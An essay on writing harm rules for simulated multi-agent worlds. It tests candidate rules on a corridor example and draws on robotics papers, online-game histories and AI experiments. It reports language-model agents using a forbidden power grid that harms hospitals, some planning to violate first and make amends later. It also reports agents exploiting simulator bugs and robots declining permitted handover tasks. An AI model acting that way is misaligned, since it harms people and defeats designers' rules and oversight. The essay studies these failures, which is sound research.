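- Blocked corridor: B is in column 3 with 6 energy. A comes over from the far corner of the right-hand room, stops in column 5 and waits there until B starves.
- Last food: One portion is left. B, in column 6, has 2 energy and could just reach it. A, in column 9, has 9 energy and eats it.
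- Lie: A tells B that there is food in the left-hand room. B searches there and starves.
- Wanted operation: At B's request, A carries out a repair that costs B 3 energy and keeps it still for six steps. Afterwards B uses energy at half the old rate.
- Fair race: A starts in the centre of the left-hand room and B in its lower right corner, both six steps from the food and with energy to spare. A coin toss decides who goes first. A wins, and B eats slightly later.

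Most designers would want a harm rule to permit the operation and the race and to forbid everything else on this list. Here are five candidate rules, roughly in order of how much they forbid:

- Health rule: No action lowers another agent's energy.
- Event list: No action brings about an event on a fixed list. Suppose the designer lists pushing another agent, lowering its energy and deleting it.
- Boundary rule: No action changes anything inside another agent's boundary without its consent.
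- Options rule: No action leaves another agent with fewer options over the next five steps than waiting would have.
- No-influence rule: Nothing an agent does changes anything another agent can observe.

An asterisk marks each verdict that differs from the one the designer wants.

| Case | Health | Event list | Boundary | Options | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | permits* | forbids | forbids | permits* | forbids |
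| Blocked corridor | permits* | permits* | permits* | forbids | forbids |
| Last food | permits* | permits* | permits* | forbids | forbids |
| Lie | permits* | permits* | permits* | permits* | forbids |
| Wanted operation | forbids* | forbids* | permits | forbids* | forbids* |
| Fair race | permits | permits | permits | forbids* | forbids* |

The no-influence rule makes the fewest mistakes, but only because it forbids everything and most of the cases are harmful.

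### Energy and forbidden events

The health rule is easy to enforce, because the programmer only has to make sure that none of the code for A's actions lowers B's energy. But this protects B only from direct damage. The push doesn't lower B's energy. In the blocked corridor, the last-food case and the lie, B starves from the world's ordinary energy loss, which A doesn't cause. The rule also forbids the operation, because it takes 3 points from B, even though it saves B more than that later.

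Changing the world is sometimes simpler than improving the rule. If energy never fell below 1, no agent could starve, although A could still trap B behind it. Widening the corridor to two cells would let B walk past A.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, worked out how a planning program could respect a list of forbidden changes. They took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They defined two kinds of constraint on a plan:

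- dont-disturb(C): if C is true before the plan starts, it is still true after every step.
- restore(C): if C is true before the plan starts, it is true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

In the paper's main example, a user tells a software agent to free up disk space, but a constraint forbids deleting any file that has no copy on tape. The planner compares the effects of each action it considers with each constraint. If deleting a file would break the constraint, the planner can first copy the file to tape or look for another way to free up space. If neither is possible, it refuses the order. Each comparison is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

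The list in the table handles the push correctly because the designer thought of pushing. It permits the blocked corridor, the last-food case and the lie because no item covers them, and it forbids the operation because the item "lowering its energy" covers it. A designer who has seen these cases can add items, but the right wording is hard to find. With dont-disturb(the corridor is empty), A could never walk through the corridor. With restore(the corridor is empty), A could walk through, but it could also stay there for as long as its plan lasts, and B would starve within ten steps. If A's goal is to stand in the corridor, the goal overrides the constraint.

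Weld and Etzioni point out that their dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other. The constraints apply only to conditions that are true at the start, so an agent can satisfy any number of them by doing nothing, even if it starves B by standing still.

The definitions also assume that the planning agent is the only cause of change. In a world with two agents, A and B, A's plan would violate dont-disturb(B has energy) whenever B ran out of energy during the plan, even if B had chosen not to eat.

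Weld and Etzioni considered requiring agents to prevent harm as well, by extending their constraints to other agents' actions. A program would then step in when a user was about to break a constraint. They worried that the program would not know what the user was trying to do, so it might tidy up while the user was still working. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

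*AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system for directing many robots with AI models, leaves out Asimov's clause about inaction. It explains that the robots can do only a limited amount and that the designers did not want to bias them towards inaction. Its rules are broad but easy to apply. A robot may not attempt tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical objects, or lift anything heavier than a book. These rules would prevent a robot from handing someone scissors but would let it put a chair in front of a door.

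### Boundaries and consent

In his "Boundaries" posts, which began in 2022, Andrew Critch proposed treating the boundaries of living things and groups as a basic concept for ethics and AI safety. These boundaries include a cell's membrane, a person's skin and a country's border. In his formal version, a boundary separates an interior from its environment, and the two affect each other only through it. The boundary leaks to the extent that knowing the environment helps predict the interior's next state when the current states of the interior and the boundary are already known.

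This idea works well in a simulated world because the designer can declare which variables belong to B and let other agents change them only if B has agreed. In the table, B's boundary contains its position, energy and memory, so the rule forbids the push. If the designer had left out position, the rule would permit the push. The rule correctly permits the operation because B requested it.

In both the blocked-corridor and last-food cases, A never touches anything inside B's boundary. The designer could extend the boundary to cover things B needs by giving B a share of the food and a right of way through the corridor. But this amounts to writing a property law for the whole world, and the simulator's verdicts about harm would then depend mostly on that law.

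The lie reaches B's memory through B's senses, which have to stay open if B is to learn anything. A rule that blocked this route would also block true messages. Requiring B's consent to each message would not help, since B would agree to hear where the food is.

Lies also weaken the consent condition. If A describes an operation that will halve B's energy use but then performs one that drains B's energy, the program still has a record of B's consent. The designer could require A to state the operation's effects in a form the program can compare with what the code does. That would work for changes to stored numbers, but not for claims about how well B will do afterwards.

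More generally, a fixed boundary protects B only against harms that cross it. An agent that wants to hurt B and is cleverer than whoever wrote the rule can look for other ways to do it.

### Counting another agent's options

Blocking a corridor is harmful because it takes away things the other agent could have done. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, measure this with a quantity called empowerment:

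E(r) = max I(Sₜ₊₁ ; Aₜ | r)

Here r is the state of the world, Aₜ is an agent's action and Sₜ₊₁ is what it senses at the next step. I is the mutual information, the number of bits the action conveys about the later observation, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action at random. For longer horizons, a sequence of actions replaces the single action. If nothing in the world is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

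Suppose B senses only its own position and A stays where it is. With A in the far corner of the right-hand room, B can reach any of 16 cells from column 3 within five steps, so its empowerment is 4 bits. With A in column 5, B can reach only 10 cells, so its empowerment is about 3.3 bits. If A moves from the corner to column 5, at least one of its steps must lower B's empowerment, and the options rule forbids that step. Once B has starved, it has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is 0.

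The rule also gets the last-food case right. If A waits, B can eat and reach 11 cells within five steps, but if A eats, B can reach only 6 before it runs out of energy.

The other verdicts are wrong for different reasons. B can reach 10 cells both before and after the push, so the rule doesn't detect that A moved B against its will. The lie also leaves B's possible moves unchanged, and the rule misses it because empowerment measures what B's actions could achieve, not whether B knows enough to choose among them.

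In the operation, B can't move for six steps, so its five-step empowerment is zero, and the benefits come too late to count. Salge and Polani describe the horizon as the main free parameter of their measure and say it would have to be much longer to account for long-term effects. However, a longer horizon is harder to compute, because B has five possible actions at each step, which makes 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Shortcuts exist, especially for simple grids, but they may not work in a world with chance events or many agents.

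The race goes wrong because any advantage for A is a disadvantage for B. A's first step, into the cell in front of the corridor, reduces the number of cells B can reach in five steps from 12 to 8. Salge and Polani note that control over a shared part of the environment is a limited resource, so if one agent has complete control of it, the other has none. A rule against any such reduction therefore forbids ordinary competition. If two starving agents had one portion of food left, the rule could forbid either of them from eating it.

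As with the harm formula, using waiting as the baseline leaves a loophole. If A is already waiting in column 6 when B walks up to the corridor, A never breaks the rule by staying there. The designer could close it by comparing B's options with the options B would have if A didn't exist. But then A would break the rule by standing on any cell that B could otherwise reach in five steps. With a horizon of ten steps, A would break the rule wherever it stood in the corridor world.

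Salge and Polani want a robot to try to increase a person's empowerment along with its own, as a secondary aim while it does its job. This is not a hard constraint, and they don't claim that it is a complete account of ethical behaviour. Their demonstrations are small simulations, some from earlier work. In one, a robot moves in front of a laser that blocks a person's way, because this lets the person reach more places. In a video game, a computer-controlled companion avoids standing right next to the player and shoots enemies that are about to kill the player. Shooting them is sensible in that game, but it reduces their empowerment to zero, so it would break a rule that protected every agent.

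An agent that values its own empowerment also tends to avoid corridors. In the corridor world, an agent can reach 10 cells within two steps from the centre of the left-hand room, but only 5 from the middle of the corridor. Salge and Polani report that the companion in a similar two-room game would not follow the player through a narrow corridor until its designers also rewarded it for being able to affect what the player sensed. This tendency would make the corridor blocked less often, but it doesn't guarantee that B will never be blocked.

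Other measures of options have different flaws. Relative reachability compares how easily an agent can get to every possible state with how easily it could have done so otherwise. If A stays in column 5 forever, B loses access to 11 of the 21 cells. If A stays on the food forever, B loses only one cell, and the measure counts this as a small loss because it gives the food cell no more weight than any other. Attainable utility measures how well an agent could still achieve each of a set of goals. If one of the goals is to stay fed, the loss of the food cell counts as serious, and corners that B has no use for can be ignored, but the designer has to choose the goals. Researchers devised both measures to limit an agent's side effects by looking at that agent's own abilities, so a harm rule would have to apply them to the other agents instead.

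### No influence at all

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the standard definition of noninterference, for computer systems that handle secrets. Applied to the corridor world, it requires that for every sequence of actions w,

what B observes after w = what B observes after w with all of A's actions removed

If the world needs an action from A at every step, "removed" can mean replaced with waiting. The definition compares two runs, so one run alone can't establish a violation. A proof can still use induction, starting with two copies of the world that agree on all data that could affect what B observes and showing that they still agree on that data after any step, even if A acts in only one of them.

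This is the only rule in the table that forbids the lie, and it does so by banning all messages. It also forbids the operation and the race, because both affect B. If B could see A, A would break the rule just by walking past.

Noninterference also conflicts with the rule against co-location. Suppose A is in a cell that both agents are allowed to enter, and B tries to move in. If the program cancels B's move, A has affected what B observes. If it moves A out of the way, B has affected A. If it does neither, both agents end up in the same cell. To satisfy both rules, the designer has to give A and B regions that never overlap.

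In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) suggests a similar constraint, a "prime directive", for advanced AI. The AI would learn which actions interfere with other intelligent agents and try to keep its behaviour statistically independent of theirs. He adds that an agent with only this constraint would be "quite embarrassed in company", so he would also give it social instincts.

### A separate world for each person

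In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) takes the idea of separate regions much further. He proposes that future AI systems give each person a simulated universe that continually adapts to that person's values. He wants to avoid combining humanity's conflicting values into one set. He assumes that someone has already worked out how to learn what each person values, and that simulations will become indistinguishable from reality.

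One objection is that people want real company. Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants could be characters without any inner life. He would also have users forget that they are in a simulation, because people who believe nothing around them is real can suffer psychologically. He says researchers should study how living in a "fake" world affects well-being.

He also allows people to visit each other's universes, or to share one if they can agree on its values, with the option of a "divorce". People who share a universe can harm each other again, so the designer still needs a harm rule there. The option to leave does help, because if B could leave the corridor world at any moment for a private room with food, A could no longer starve it by blocking the corridor. But A could still push B suddenly, or persuade it to stay by lying.

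Separate universes also depend on shared hardware. Yampolskiy mentions that people with extreme preferences might sabotage other universes or the real world that runs them. He also raises the problem of how a central AI would divide resources, and leaves hardware security to later work.

Characters inside the private world might also be harmed. Yampolskiy would let a user act malevolently there, which is harmless only if the characters feel nothing. It may be hard to be sure of that if they are realistic enough to pass for people.

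The ELYSIUM proposal, another plan for separate individual utopias, tries to deal with this through rules. Each person has an AI advocate that builds a private world for them. The rules ban unwanted torture, forbid using a private world as a weapon against someone else, and require that created minds consent to being created.

However, an advocate could follow these rules and still do harm. Suppose one person's moral views require the punishment of heretics, and a stranger in another world is a heretic. The advocate can't reach the stranger, but it could create a mind that the stranger would regard as a version of himself. It could design this mind to consent enthusiastically to its own creation and then suffer from purely internal causes, so that nobody is torturing it. Even if the designers blocked information between the worlds so that the advocate never learned that the stranger exists,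 it could still create people of the same general type and mistreat them in ways that barely pass the tests. Requiring informed consent and an easy way out would rule out the worst cases, though no sharp line separates willing participants from people who agree unwisely.

Rules for dividing up the hardware can also be dangerous. Suppose anyone could stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses. This would discourage people from interfering lightly. But if everyone started with an equal share, ten people with modest needs could give up nine of their shares to shut down nine others completely, and live on the one that remained.

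### Can a program decide whether harm will result?

Even with an agreed definition of harm, no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will cause harm (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021). The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide in every case whether another program will eventually stop.

Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program P and input x, we could write a new program that runs P on x in isolation and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether P stops, for every P and x. Turing showed that this is impossible.

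This rules out a checker that works for everything, but a designer only needs one for a particular world. If harm is a condition on states, the corridor world is small enough for a computer to find every state that could lead to harm. Weld and Etzioni similarly kept their checks fast by restricting what the constraints could express. They considered having the agent prove that each action was harmless, using a general logic of time, but rejected this as computationally intractable.

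Because a shield accounts for every action an agent might take, only the world has to be simple enough to analyse, not the agents' programs. The analysis can still fail if the world has unlimited space and agents can build computers in it. An agent could then build a machine that walls B in when some calculation ends, and whether the calculation ever ends may be undecidable.

The designer can also block everything that the checker has not proved safe. A correct checker then never lets harm through, but it will always block some harmless programs. If it eventually approved every harmless program, the designer could find out whether any given program is harmful by running it alongside the checker until either the harm occurred or the checker approved the program. This would contradict the theorem. In practice, most of the unnecessary blocking would probably come from limited computing time.

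None of this helps to choose the definition. A checker for the health rule could be perfect and would still approve the blocked corridor.

### How robot researchers label harm

Researchers who test robots have to decide what counts as harm before they can count it. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, test whether AI models that control a simulated household robot refuse dangerous instructions. They call an instruction unsafe if the resulting plan contains at least one action a for which

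harm(a, x) > τₓ

where x is a person, an object or the robot itself, harm(a, x) is an estimate of how much damage the action does to x, and τₓ is a threshold for x that someone can set by hand from data. This looks like a rule that a simulator could evaluate, but the formula leaves both the estimate and the threshold open. In practice, Liu and colleagues wrote a core set of dangerous instructions themselves and had AI models generate more in the same style. The benchmark has 1,350 hazardous tasks, sorted into harm to humans, to the environment and to the robot.

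One of their examples of harm to humans is an instruction to trap someone in a bathroom, and most people would agree that it is harmful. The situation is like the blocked corridor in another setting. But people base that judgment on their understanding of the instruction, and the word "trap" already implies harm. A simulator with data only on the robot's position in front of a door would have much less information for judging whether the robot was causing harm.

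*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels what robots do rather than what people tell them to do. In its benchmark, an AI model controls a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real-world ones. The researchers use a single label for actual and potential harm, where potential harm means a situation that would probably cause damage if nobody stepped in. They combined the two because separating them would require judging how close each run came to real damage, and people would judge this differently.

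Some of their more specific rules are close to what a simulator could enforce. For example, in tasks where the robot has to plan around a hazard, any path over a protected object or region counts as harm, even if nothing happens. Carrying a cup of milk over a power strip without spilling any therefore counts as harm. Much like the co-location rule, this rule depends on positions rather than on what would otherwise have happened.

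Zhu and colleagues use code to check simulated runs for events such as a held object touching a person or an electronic device entering a liquid. But they say they can't define every possible hazard in advance, so a human reviewer looks at every run and decides the final label.

They also test a filter that checks the user's instruction, each proposed action, and certain steps that can't be undone, such as opening the gripper. With the filter, the share of GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs that ended in harm fell from 11.23% to zero in 276 runs. For Gemini 4 Argon, it fell only from 9.06% to 5.80%. The filter uses an AI model to score safety and allows the action if the score is high enough, so it is a learned judgment rather than a hard constraint.

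With the filter on the real arm, four leading models caused no harm in 13 runs each, and each safely completed 11 tasks. The two tasks they failed were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and putting a knife down close to someone's hand at that person's request. In some of these runs, the robot lifted its arm and then declined to continue, or moved the knife far from the hand and never delivered it.

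## What online worlds and agent societies show

Operators of online worlds have tried rules like these on large numbers of inventive and sometimes hostile people. The cases below are weak evidence of how much a rule reduced harm, because none was a controlled experiment, but they are better evidence of how people get around rules.

### LambdaMOO

Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox, opened LambdaMOO to the public in 1991. Players in this text-only world read descriptions of a large house, typed what their characters did, and could program new rooms and objects. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*, everything in the world was an object, including the players' characters, and the software could let only an object's creator change it. This restriction resembles the boundary rule from the previous section.

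Julian Dibbell's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993) describes what happened there one evening in March 1993. A player called Mr. Bungle had a "voodoo doll", a program that attributed actions to other people's characters. In the crowded living room, he used it to make several characters appear to perform violent sexual acts. Someone ejected him, but the doll worked at any distance, so he continued from his own room. He stopped only when an experienced player trapped him in a cage that blocked the doll. Another player, who didn't know what he had done, soon let him out.

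The software did have some hard constraints. For example, a character could leave a room only through an exit, and only players in the same room could read what a character said or did there. The attack didn't break any of them. The doll printed sentences but didn't change the victims' characters, so a rule against lowering another agent's energy would not have covered it. A rule against occupying the same place wouldn't have helped either, since Bungle continued the attack from another room. The attack harmed the people reading. One victim told Dibbell months later that she had been in tears when she wrote about the attack the day after it happened.

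A rule against attributing actions to another player's character without permission would have stopped the doll. LambdaMOO already had a popular type of character that let players choose who could use certain commands on them. But Bungle could still have typed a similar scene as a description of what his own character was doing.

Players could also type @gag to hide another player's text from their own screens. As Dibbell points out, this couldn't help with text the victim had already read, and everyone else in the room could still see what the gagged player wrote.

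Four months before the attack, Curtis had announced that the administrators, known as wizards, would make only technical decisions and leave social ones to the players, so nobody had clear authority to punish Bungle. About 30 players met to discuss the case but reached no decision. One wizard then deleted Bungle's account on his own initiative. Bungle soon returned as "Dr. Jest", because the registration program treated anyone with a new internet account as a new person.

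Curtis then set up binding votes. According to Stanford University's *The Government of LambdaMoo*, a petition that passed an initial check needed support equal to 5% of the average turnout to reach a ballot, and a two-to-one majority to win. The wizards would write a winning petition into the program. Within eight months, players had a system of arbitration and a command for ejecting disruptive guests.

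This didn't settle matters for long. The atmosphere grew increasingly bitter, and many core members stopped logging in, according to 50 Years of Text Games. In 1994, LambdaMOO barred a player without following its own dispute procedures, and the next year ballots on a bill of rights and a constitution failed, according to Stanford University. About three and a half years after the original announcement, the wizards took back the power to make social decisions. In a statement reposted on a forum under the title *Shutdown-petition*, they explained that the line between technical and social decisions "is not a clear one, and never can be".

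That conclusion applies to any designer of a simulated world. Deciding whether to allow voodoo dolls is a technical choice about which programs the server will run, and it also determines what players can do to each other.

### Ultima Online

In the early years of Ultima Online, a graphical fantasy game released in 1997, players could kill each other in much of the world. Its developers first tried to discourage this by counting each player's murders and penalizing those with high counts. According to Altered Gamer's *History Of Multiplayer PC Games*, this had little effect because killers left their characters logged in and unattended until their counts fell, or travelled in groups too large for others to defeat.

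Gordon Walton, a former executive producer of Ultima Online, later said that attacks by other players were driving away over 70% of newcomers (Engadget, *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online*, 2015).

In May 2000, the developers of *Ultima Online* split its world into two lands with the same map. In Felucca, players could still attack anyone. In Trammel, they could attack only players who had agreed to fight. Trammel's rule was a hard constraint, but players could choose whether to be bound by it, because they could travel between the lands using special stones. Killing remained fairly common in Felucca, according to GameSpot's review of the expansion.

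Walton said that Trammel doubled the number of players. Altered Gamer, citing a blog post, reports that subscriptions rose from 110,000 to 220,000. The ban on attacks was probably not the only cause. According to UOGuide's *Ultima Online*, the split also doubled the land, which gave players more space for houses and easier access to materials. The expansion was also aimed at new players.

Walton regretted that players who enjoyed hunting others were left with only each other to hunt. The basic idea still spread, and most games of this type now have separate zones or servers for fights between players, according to Mein-MMO's *Why are PvE and PvP separated in MMORPGs today?*

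Trammel's rule worked like a list of forbidden events, mainly attacks by players on other players. Monsters could still kill people, so a player could lead a dangerous monster to someone who wasn't ready for it, and the program would record the monster as the killer. To forbid this, the developers would have had to distinguish luring a monster from running away from one, and the two can involve exactly the same movements.

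### The Corrupted Blood outbreak

In September 2005, a spell called Corrupted Blood spread like a disease through World of Warcraft, an online game run by Blizzard. A powerful monster cast the spell on players who fought it. The spell repeatedly drained a character's health and could jump to others nearby. Blizzard intended it to stay in the area where the fight took place.

Players' animal companions could catch the disease too. If a player dismissed an infected companion during the fight and called it back in a city, the companion was still infected and spread the disease there. Computer-controlled townspeople caught it without dying and kept passing it on. The disease killed weak characters almost at once.

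The game's limits on attacks between players didn't cover the infection, because a monster's spell caused the damage. No character outside the fight was supposed to be infected, but this invariant failed because a dismissed companion kept its infection in storage. Restart code that ignores the rule against two agents occupying the same place is a similar oversight. The next section covers such errors in more detail.

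Blizzard tried to quarantine the affected areas, but some players ignored the quarantine. Blizzard eventually ended the outbreak by resetting servers and changing the code so that companions could no longer carry the disease.

In 2007, Eric Lofgren and Nina Fefferman described the outbreak in a medical journal and suggested that online games could help researchers study how people behave in epidemics. Some players had tried to heal the sick, while others had deliberately infected as many people as they could. A rule against overlapping bodies would not have prevented the deliberate infections, because the disease could jump across a gap. A minimum distance greater than the disease's range would have stopped the spread, but it would also have kept people apart in the crowded cities.

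### Meta's Personal Boundary

Meta introduced such a minimum distance in February 2022, after users of its virtual-reality platforms reported that others had groped their avatars. Its Personal Boundary put an invisible circle with a radius of about two feet around each avatar, which kept avatars roughly four feet (1.2 m) apart. When someone reached another avatar's boundary, the software stopped their forward movement. Users could still reach out and touch hands.

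At first, the boundary was on for everyone. In March 2022, Meta let users turn it off, keep it on only for non-friends, or keep it on for everyone. When two people with different settings met, the stricter setting applied. This handles consent simply, because nobody can come closer unless both people's settings allow it.

The minimum distance raises the same problem as the corridor. If no avatar may come within four feet of another, one person standing in the middle of a doorway less than eight feet wide can keep everyone else out. Meta said that users would still be able to move past another avatar, so nobody could use the boundary to trap people or block entrances. This exception is sensible, but it means the minimum distance isn't a hard constraint in narrow spaces.

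There is little public evidence of the feature's effect. In May 2022, the campaign group SumOfUs reported that users had sexually assaulted a researcher's avatar in Horizon Worlds, one of the platforms. The boundary was off at the time, so the case doesn't show that the mechanism failed, but a rule that users can switch off is weaker because others can try to persuade them to do so. Even when it is on, the boundary doesn't stop people from shouting abuse or following someone around.

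### Motives that artificial agents may not share

Some of this behaviour depended on human motives. When players asked Mr. Bungle why he had done it, he described the attack as a psychological device that had no consequences for his real life. The people who spread Corrupted Blood on purpose were probably curious, bored or malicious. An artificial agent has no reason to torment others for fun unless its training has given it one.

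However, an agent can find the same gaps without malice. A learning program that tries actions at random could discover that a dismissed companion keeps its infection, and would keep exploiting this if infecting others increased its reward. A program could also wait for a murder count to fall more easily than a person could, because it doesn't get tired of waiting.

Bungle could return under another name because of how LambdaMOO registered its users. The designer of a closed simulation assigns every agent its identity, and so can prevent such returns unless agents can copy themselves.

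The harm itself may carry over less well to artificial agents. The victims in LambdaMOO suffered because they understood the text and identified with their characters. Virtual reality users find it disturbing when an avatar stands too close because they feel as if they have bodies there. An artificial agent without welfare wouldn't suffer in either way. But text can still change what a language model does, so one agent can use it to make another lose energy, as in the lie about food.

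Players could also leave, a protection that simulated agents usually lack. The loss of new customers gave Ultima Online's developers a reason to act, even though their program had no definition of harm. If agents in a simulation can't leave, their designer won't get this warning.

### Language models with a forbidden source of energy

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested language models in a world somewhat like the corridor world. Four agents, all running the same model, try to survive for 13 turns. Each loses one unit of energy per turn and shuts down permanently if it runs out. They can draw energy from a shared battery, give energy to each other, or take 10 units at a time from a power grid.

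The agents read in their prompt that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it is forbidden and directly harms people. The simulator counts violations of this ban but doesn't prevent them, so an agent that uses the grid still gets the energy.

Other rules in the same world are hard constraints. An agent can draw from the battery only in the battery room, use the grid only at its access point, and give energy away only if both agents are at a discussion table. The prompt states these rules as well, but an agent that tries to break one fails. The study therefore lets us compare the two kinds of rule, although Mohammadi and Yavari didn't design it for that purpose.

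They tested 11 models with three levels of starting energy and ran each combination ten times. At the lowest level, agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid an average of 36 times per run, in 69% of their turns. They still used it about 25 times per run at the highest level, where each agent began with 30 units, more than twice what it needed to survive. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents used it less than once per run on average at every level.

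The models would probably harm people less readily than these numbers suggest. The hospitals exist only as a sentence in the prompt, and the prompt gives survival as each agent's primary goal. It also lists using the grid under "Allowed Actions", so some models may have treated it as a legitimate move in a game. All the models are from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Still, the results show that a prompt that was enough for one model had little effect on another, while the rules about location held for all of them.

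Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to reduce violations by two of the worst offenders. In one version, they added text to the prompt saying that using the grid makes the agent feel guilty and want to make amends. In another, once an agent had used the grid, the program told it that it felt guilty. The last version also stored these episodes in the agent's memory. The versions also covered satisfaction from cooperating. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

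| Starting energy | Model | No addition | Guilt in the prompt | Guilt after the act | Guilt after the act, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| High | Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen 2.5 72B | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Low | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
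| Low | Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Mohammadi and Yavari's conclusion that feedback after the act works far better than text in the prompt held for Qwen when energy was scarce. When energy was plentiful, both models committed fewer violations with the text in the prompt than with feedback alone. Memory helped in every case, but no version eliminated violations.

Some agents with guilt in their prompts treated it as another finite penalty. They decided to use the grid first and make up for it later by giving energy to other agents, which did not help the hospitals.

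If the simulator had blocked requests to use the grid, there would have been no violations, but that wouldn't have taught the agents to share the battery. At the lowest energy level, the battery held just enough for all four agents to survive if they divided it equally. The two models that used the grid least, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, had survival rates of only 45% and 40% at that level. With the grid closed, the other models would also have had to share the battery, and they might have done no better.

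Designers can also put a rule in the agents' own code, between the prompt and the world. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated city for language-model agents, whose built-in logic makes them keep personal space and obey traffic signals. Such a rule doesn't depend on how a model interprets its prompt, but it constrains only agents that use this logic. Only the world's own physics can keep an agent with different code from crowding the others.

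### Contact that helps

In Mohammadi and Yavari's world, agents have to meet before one can give energy to another, so a ban on two agents being in the same room would remove the only direct way to rescue an agent that is running out. Without the added guilt and satisfaction, the ban would have made little difference, because eight of the 11 models never gave any energy away in the runs with the least energy. But with feedback and memory, Gemini 2.0 Flash made 5.6 transfers per run at that level, worth 15.8 units in total, which is more than the 12.5 units one agent needs to survive the whole simulation.

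The existing rule about location already blocked an attempt to help. In one run, an agent that had been told it felt guilty tried to give energy to an agent beside it at the grid's access point, but the transfer failed because they weren't at the discussion table.

How much a ban on co-location restricts agents depends on the size of a "place". If a place is a room, the ban prevents all meetings, including the one at which LambdaMOO's players discussed Mr. Bungle. If it is the space that one body fills, agents can still stand next to each other, talk and exchange objects. A designer can also make exceptions, such as allowing several agents on the food cell of the corridor world, so that an agent standing there no longer starves the others.

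The rules could also let agents in neighbouring cells give each other energy. If only the giver can start a transfer, A can feed B when B is stranded in the corridor, but A can't take B's energy by force. A could still talk B into giving energy away, for example by promising to bring food and then not returning.

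## Faults in the simulator and the layer beneath it

Blizzard meant the Corrupted Blood infection to stay in one part of its game, but its code let animal companions carry the infection out. Players found that fault by accident. Programs that search for high scores are more likely to find such faults, because they try far more things than people do and repeat whatever raises their score.

### Evolved creatures and hide-and-seek

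*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of experiments in which a program copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps those that score best. In several, the designs benefited from errors in the simulated physics.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of connected blocks. Some of his swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each time step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step then multiplies its energy by

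1 + (2πfΔt)²

where f is the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of 0.01 s, for example, a part that swings once per second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that swings ten times per second gains 39%. Slow movements therefore look almost right, while fast ones supply free energy. Sims's jumping creatures found a different fault, in the collision code. If they knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air.

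Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, some of which moved by overlapping with the ground. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. These robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the overlap. The simulator then pushed the cells out again, and these repeated pushes carried the robots across the floor.

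Another search broke the co-location rule. William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point, a case the physicists' energy model didn't cover. The physicists patched the model, but the search then found a result that broke another physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. They could do this because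 agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it.

The engine applied the designers' movement rule correctly here, but the rule allowed more than they realised. Baker and colleagues also mention agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics, and hiders that ran away from the play area behind boxes. In the published version, an agent loses 10 points for going too far outside that area, so the boundary is only a soft constraint.

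### Why a search finds what testing misses

Suppose the corridor world has a bug that lets A walk through B after one particular sequence of eight moves. If each move is one of five actions, a random sequence of eight has a 1 in 390,625 chance of triggering the bug. A tester who tries 10,000 random sequences has about a 2.5% chance of finding it. An agent that tries ten million during training will trigger it about 26 times on average, and if walking through B leads to food, training will make the agent repeat the sequence.

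Many faults are easier to find because exploiting them even slightly earns some reward. A creature that twitches slightly faster swims slightly faster, so each improvement leads to the next. Competition also helps agents find faults, since every defence gives the other side a reason to look for a way around it. Baker and colleagues ran 380 million games of 240 steps each, or about 91 billion steps. Human testers can't play that much, and they mostly try what they expect players to do.

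Reinforcement learning exploits a simulator's error only if the error raises the agent's score and the search reaches it. The claim in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) that reinforcement learning will inevitably exploit a simulator's tiniest inaccuracies is therefore too strong. Collections of anecdotes can't show how often such exploitation happens, because people rarely submit experiments in which nothing odd happened, and Lehman and colleagues selected their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

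### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The problem has continued since the early simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with some of the same authors, presents 26 more accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them new. In one group of these accounts, agents did things their developers had thought the training environment made impossible.

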